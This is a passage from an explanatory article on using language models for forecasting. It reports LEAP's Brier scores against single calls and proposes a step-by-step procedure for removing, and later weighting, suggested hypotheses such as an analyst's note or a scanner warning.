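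Suppose the prior gives Ruiz 50%, Okafor 30% and Lind 20% (invented figures). A poll is twice as likely if Ruiz is going to win as if either rival is, and an endorsement is three times as likely if Okafor is going to win. Multiplying gives 100, 90 and 20, which the program rescales to 48%, 43% and 10%. Ruiz would have 67% without the endorsement, so a user can see that it lowered Ruiz's chances by 19 points.

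Chen and colleagues compared LEAP with a single call given the same evidence all at once, using forecasting questions and research questions that already had answers. Accuracy was 2 to 8 percentage points higher with LEAP in all five models.

| Model | Brier score, all evidence at once | Brier score, LEAP |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.231 | 0.237 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.233 | 0.234 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.264 | 0.252 |
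| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.274 | 0.210 |
| Grok 4.20 Fast | 0.297 | 0.192 |

On a smaller set of questions, LEAP also cut the calibration error from 0.184 to 0.088. Its Brier score there was 0.206, compared with 0.269 for the single call, but it worsened to 0.281 without the prior.

LEAP used about twice as many tokens as the single call, mostly because it repeats each judgment to check that the labels are stable. Without the repeats, it used 2% more tokens than the single call and still scored 0.222.

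Every LEAP call lists the options, so the hypothesis isn't hidden. If naming the options inflated the likelihood of each by the same factor, that factor would cancel when the program rescales the results, but the effect of a suggestion that favours one option would not. Chen and colleagues' results show that separate judgments can improve forecasts. They don't show that separate judgments protect against a misleading mention, because no suggestions were planted in the prompts.

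### A procedure for forecasting and review tools

A tool could combine several of these remedies. Suppose it has to forecast the election between Ruiz, Okafor and Lind, and the request includes an analyst's note predicting that Ruiz will win.

1. Remove the note from the prompt and store it. Christian and Mazor tested this kind of redaction for race, gender and the user's side in a dispute, but not for a named hypothesis. Because the models' own redactions leaked, a person or a fixed rule should do the removal.
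2. List every possible outcome and check that exactly one must happen. Yuan and colleagues tested this step with models that wrote and checked the lists. They reviewed 50 of the approved partitions by hand and found no mistakes.
3. Ask about each candidate in a separate call, using the same articles for all three, and average several runs. Yuan and colleagues tested the averaging, but their system ran a new search for each question.
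4. If the total is above 100%, divide by it. Forecasts of 55%, 40% and 30% become 44%, 32% and 24%. Wang and Stengel-Eskin tested division on factual questions. On forecasts, Yuan and colleagues tested projection, which is a similar correction.
5. Add the note back as evidence. If the analyst's record gives it a likelihood ratio of 2, Ruiz's share doubles from 44 to 88 against 32 and 24, which gives 61%, 22% and 17%. LEAP combines evidence in this way, but it uses the model's own labels. None of these studies tested adding back a deleted opinion.
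6. Record the forecasts from before and after step 5, and compare their Brier scores once the results are known. If adding such notes doesn't improve the scores, drop the step or lower the likelihood ratio.

For a tool that reviews code, step 4 matters less because the probabilities of the two outcomes, faulty and sound, often add up to roughly 100% already. Steps 1 and 5 matter more. Suppose the model gives a file a 10% chance of being vulnerable when the prompt leaves out a scanner's warning. If the scanner flags 80% of vulnerable files and 20% of sound ones, its warning has a likelihood ratio of 4 and raises the probability to 31%. The right ratio is smaller if the scanner mostly reacts to flaws that the 10% estimate already reflects. The developers would have to estimate the ratio from files they know to be vulnerable or sound, including plenty of sound ones. None of these studies includes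 such an estimate.
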